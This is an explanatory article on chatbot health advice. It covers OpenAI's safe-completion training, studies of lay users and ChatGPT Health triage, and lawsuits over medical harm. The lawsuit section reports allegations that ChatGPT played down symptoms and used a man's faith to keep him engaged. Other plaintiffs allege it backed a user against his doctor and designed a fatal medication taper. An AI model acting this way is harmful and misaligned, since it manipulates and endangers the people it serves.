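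OpenAI did not address any of this when Live Science asked about the case in August 2025. A spokesperson instead pointed to the company's service terms, under which its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and to its terms of use, under which users should not rely on the output as "a sole source of truth". The spokesperson added that OpenAI's safety teams work to reduce risks and train the products to prompt users to seek professional advice. The clause on diagnosis and treatment hardly applies to a healthy man experimenting with his diet. The warning about a sole source is more relevant, but he would have had to remember it while reading an answer that gave him no particular reason for doubt.

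### Safe completions

Two days after the case report appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a new kind of safety training, "safe completions". 404 Media's article on the case described it as a measure for questions that "might be ambiguous or harmful". The man's question may well have been ambiguous, but OpenAI uses the idea in a narrower sense in its documents.

Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone planning a display or building a bomb. An older model, o3, answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, explained why, and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

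The method has two stages, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe in detail. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then it practises on safety-related prompts, and automatic graders score each response for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

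*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe response receives no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one receives little. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. This comparison used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each.

This training would probably not help with a question about replacing chloride. It deals with uncertainty about whether a user means harm, and the man meant none. Yuan and colleagues tested illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate, and private or sensitive information, but not accidental poisoning. A plain list of halides would presumably get full marks for safety and high marks for helpfulness. The graders also see only the prompt and the response, so if the prompt does not mention food, they have no more evidence than the model that the question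 is about food. The three kinds of response also do not include asking the user for more information.

One part of the definition of helpfulness, support for the user's "underlying well-being", could let a grader reward a warning about eating bromide, but only if the grader recognised the danger.

OpenAI's separate work on health answers relates more closely to the physicians' complaint. When it launched GPT-5, the company said the model was more likely than its predecessors to flag concerns and ask questions about health. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users,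 failed to seek needed context less often than both the older models and the physicians who wrote answers. This weakens Eichenberger and colleagues' presumption that a medical professional would ask, at least for professionals answering in writing.

Other models still have trouble detecting when a question leaves out key information. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on questions about non-prescription medicines. The correct answer was yes, no, or "ambiguous" if a key fact was missing. Each model answered every question five times, and accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. Some models often approved doses that the rules prohibited, while others had difficulty identifying permitted doses or missing information. Instructions to check the dose, the timing and any missing facts made the models more cautious but sometimes less accurate.

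All of those questions were clearly about taking medicine. A question about chloride with no context gives a model less information, so the model must first identify that the question might be about someone's health.

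## Studies of chatbot health advice and the dispute over responsibility

A report of one patient cannot show how often chatbots harm people who ask them about health. Calculating that rate would require the number of people harmed, which nobody knows, and the number who ask, which is easier to estimate, at least for the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults turn to AI for health information and advice. The poll reached 1,343 adults in February and March, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. Its result implies more than 80 million users, so even a very low rate of harm would affect many people.

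### Good answers that don't reach the user

A chatbot's medical knowledge is a poor guide to how much it helps people. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions.

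The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any method they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. All the groups were about equally bad at choosing what to do, with roughly 43% of answers correct.

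On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. About 26 percentage points of the gap therefore arose because the model never named a relevant condition, and at least 34 points arose after it had named one.

Users' incomplete descriptions seem to explain much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The second loss came from users choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

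The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

If the bromide patient asked only about chloride, his conversation failed in the first of these ways, because he didn't tell ChatGPT he was thinking about food. Unlike most of the participants, who tended to overlook good suggestions, he then acted on a bad one.

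The trial has clear limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to play a patient, without a real patient's fear or physical symptoms, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models. If OpenAI is right that its recent models ask for missing context more often, users should now leave out less information, but that would not help them choose among the models' suggestions.

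When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult, so simulated patients are not an adequate substitute for a new trial.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invites users to upload their medical records and data from health apps, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The following month, researchers at a New York hospital system reported that in 52% of emergencies the tool recommended less urgent care than physicians thought necessary (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had designed the product for follow-up questions,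 not a single answer, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% to 33 failures in 64 answers about just four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The original researchers had presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

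Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the four cases to six other models. The under-triage rate was 17% in the original multiple-choice format and 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words. In every free-text failure, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day, but the graders scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it is safe, but they do make 52% a poor estimate of how often the product would fail a real patient.

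### Real conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied real conversations rather than invented patients. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026, and identified 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers for safety from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of any harm and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or lower.

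About one in five conversations was high-risk, with rates from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was 33 to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions and 8 to 12% for general health information.

The risk of health advice can depend on who receives it. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but may be serious for someone with an ulcer. The researchers therefore had Gemini rescore 5,657 of the conversations with a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. Fitness advice showed the largest increase, at 26 to 30 points. These conversations came from only 427 users and were already riskier than average, so the resulting high-risk rates of 43 to 52% do not apply to health conversations in general.

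One author read 128 high-risk conversations to find out what had gone wrong. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them, counting those where it left out safety warnings. In 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the situation was. Other conversations contained unsafe dosage guidance, risky diagnoses, or encouragement to rely on the chatbot instead of seeking help.

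A missing warning was also the problem when people asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride. But the researchers selected conversations by topic before scoring them, so this study would probably have missed a conversation like the bromide patient's if he mentioned neither food nor health.

Newer models did not do better. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the researchers had few conversations with that model. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reports of improving health answers, but the scoring may explain part of it. Since the worst answer determines the score, a longer conversation is more likely to count as high-risk even if its individual answers are no worse. Suppose that 5% of answers are high-risk, independently of one another. The chance that a conversation contains at least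 one is then:

three answers: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

six answers: 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that the rise may have occurred because newer models sustain longer conversations and refuse less often. A rate per answer would help separate these explanations. The rise remained when they adjusted for country and type of question, but they could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it.

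All of these figures rely on a language model's judgment of risk, and the researchers do not know what happened to the users afterwards. The author who read the high-risk conversations found a concrete failing in every one, which gives some reassurance about false alarms, but this check could not show how many dangerous answers Gemini had missed. The participants were volunteers from a crowdworking site, and in India and Pakistan they were disproportionately young and male.

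The study also has no comparison group. It did not score the safety of the alternatives to ChatGPT, which for someone who lives far from a clinic may be a relative's guess or no advice at all.

### Who should prevent the harm?

Clinicians can help by asking patients whether they use AI for health advice, as Eichenberger and colleagues advise. The question takes a few seconds, and with a third of US adults using AI for health, many patients will say yes. Asking what they have changed as a result may be more useful, because a patient might not think to mention a new salt. But by the time a clinician asks either question, the patient has already acted on the advice and may be too ill to answer.

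Teaching people to use chatbots more carefully could prevent harm earlier. It would also help people who run models on their own computers, where no company monitors their use. Some participants in the UK trial steered the conversation away from a chatbot's mistake, so people without medical training can catch errors. In the bromide case, looking up whether the chemical was poisonous before eating it would probably have prevented the poisoning.

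Some critics object that this emphasis on "AI literacy" shifts responsibility from chatbot companies to their users. They compare this to what the gambling industry did when it steered research and policy towards individual problem gamblers and away from its own practices. On this view, a company that promotes its chatbot as an expert, and earns more when people trust it, should not blame users for trusting it.

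*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* advises users to be cautious but says this probably won't be enough, since most people are poorly equipped to assess medical content. The UK trial supports this view, because participants were hardly better than chance at identifying the chatbot's correct suggestions. The critics' case is strongest when an answer is accurate but leaves out a danger, as the answers about chloride did, because even users who can check an odd claim are unlikely to notice a missing warning.

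Restricting chatbots would also have drawbacks. Among people who used AI for health information, 19% told KFF that a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% cited not having a regular provider as a major reason. Chatbots are available at any hour, can put medical jargon into plain language, and may be easier to ask about something embarrassing. The AAFP considers them helpful for low-stakes tasks such as preparing questions for a doctor's visit.

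Chatbots sometimes find what doctors have missed. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 news story in which ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Like the bromide case, such stories are limited as evidence because one case cannot show how often chatbots help or harm people. In the UK trial, people using chatbots did no better than those using ordinary sources, but all the participants could search the internet, and they were not trying to solve a rare case that their doctors could not.

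A different proposal is to make the harms easier to see. Doctors record their advice in patients' charts, and harmful drugs generate reports of side effects, but harmful chatbot advice usually leaves no record outside the company. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* calls for giving users a right to obtain their own health conversations, creating a reporting system modelled on the one for drugs, and giving independent researchers access to deployed systems.

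ChatGPT users can already download their chat histories, as volunteers in the four-country study did with OpenAI's export tool. An export might have shown what the bromide patient read, if he still had the account and had not deleted the conversation. But his physicians would have had no established system for reporting it. Such a system could reveal patterns, such as several people poisoned by the same salt substitute, but it would not yield a reliable rate of harm, because many people would never connect an illness with something they had read on a chatbot.

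The paper also recommends that companies treat health questions as a separate category and answer them only from sources that medical societies have vetted. That would probably not have helped with a question that mentioned only chloride.

Its most far-reaching proposal is to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. The argument is that a disclaimer costs a company almost nothing, while liability would give it a reason to test its product properly. In May 2026 a Munich court found that advising users to verify results does not free a provider from responsibility for them. It ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI search summaries. The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations, not health.

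Liability could also make chatbots so cautious that they send almost everyone to a doctor. ChatGPT Health already recommended an unnecessary appointment in 64.8% of the nonurgent cases in the triage test, according to Word & Brown.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Several plaintiffs are asking California courts to hold OpenAI responsible for medical advice. On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)). He alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, played down his symptoms for months and used his faith to keep him engaged. According to the complaint, ChatGPT called tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous" (The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*). In July 2025 he had a massive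 pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors said his immobility had probably made it worse, and he says ChatGPT had urged him to stay in his recliner.

Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence, practising medicine without a licence, and violating California's consumer protection and privacy laws. He seeks damages and wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent auditors consider it safe. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the matter. One of his lawyers counters, in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that OpenAI actively promotes itself as a reliable source of medical guidance.

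Before he sued, a family had also alleged unlicensed practice in a May 2026 suit over dosing recommendations that they link to a fatal overdose, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

Two more cases followed in the autumn. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

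These are allegations. When The Next Web covered the Winters suit in July, courts had not yet decided whether a chatbot in such a case is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool the user misused.

The bromide patient would probably have a weaker claim than any of these plaintiffs. Winters can quote what ChatGPT told him, and the overdose complaint describes detailed advice tailored to one person. The only known evidence in the bromide case is the patient's memory of a general statement about chemistry.
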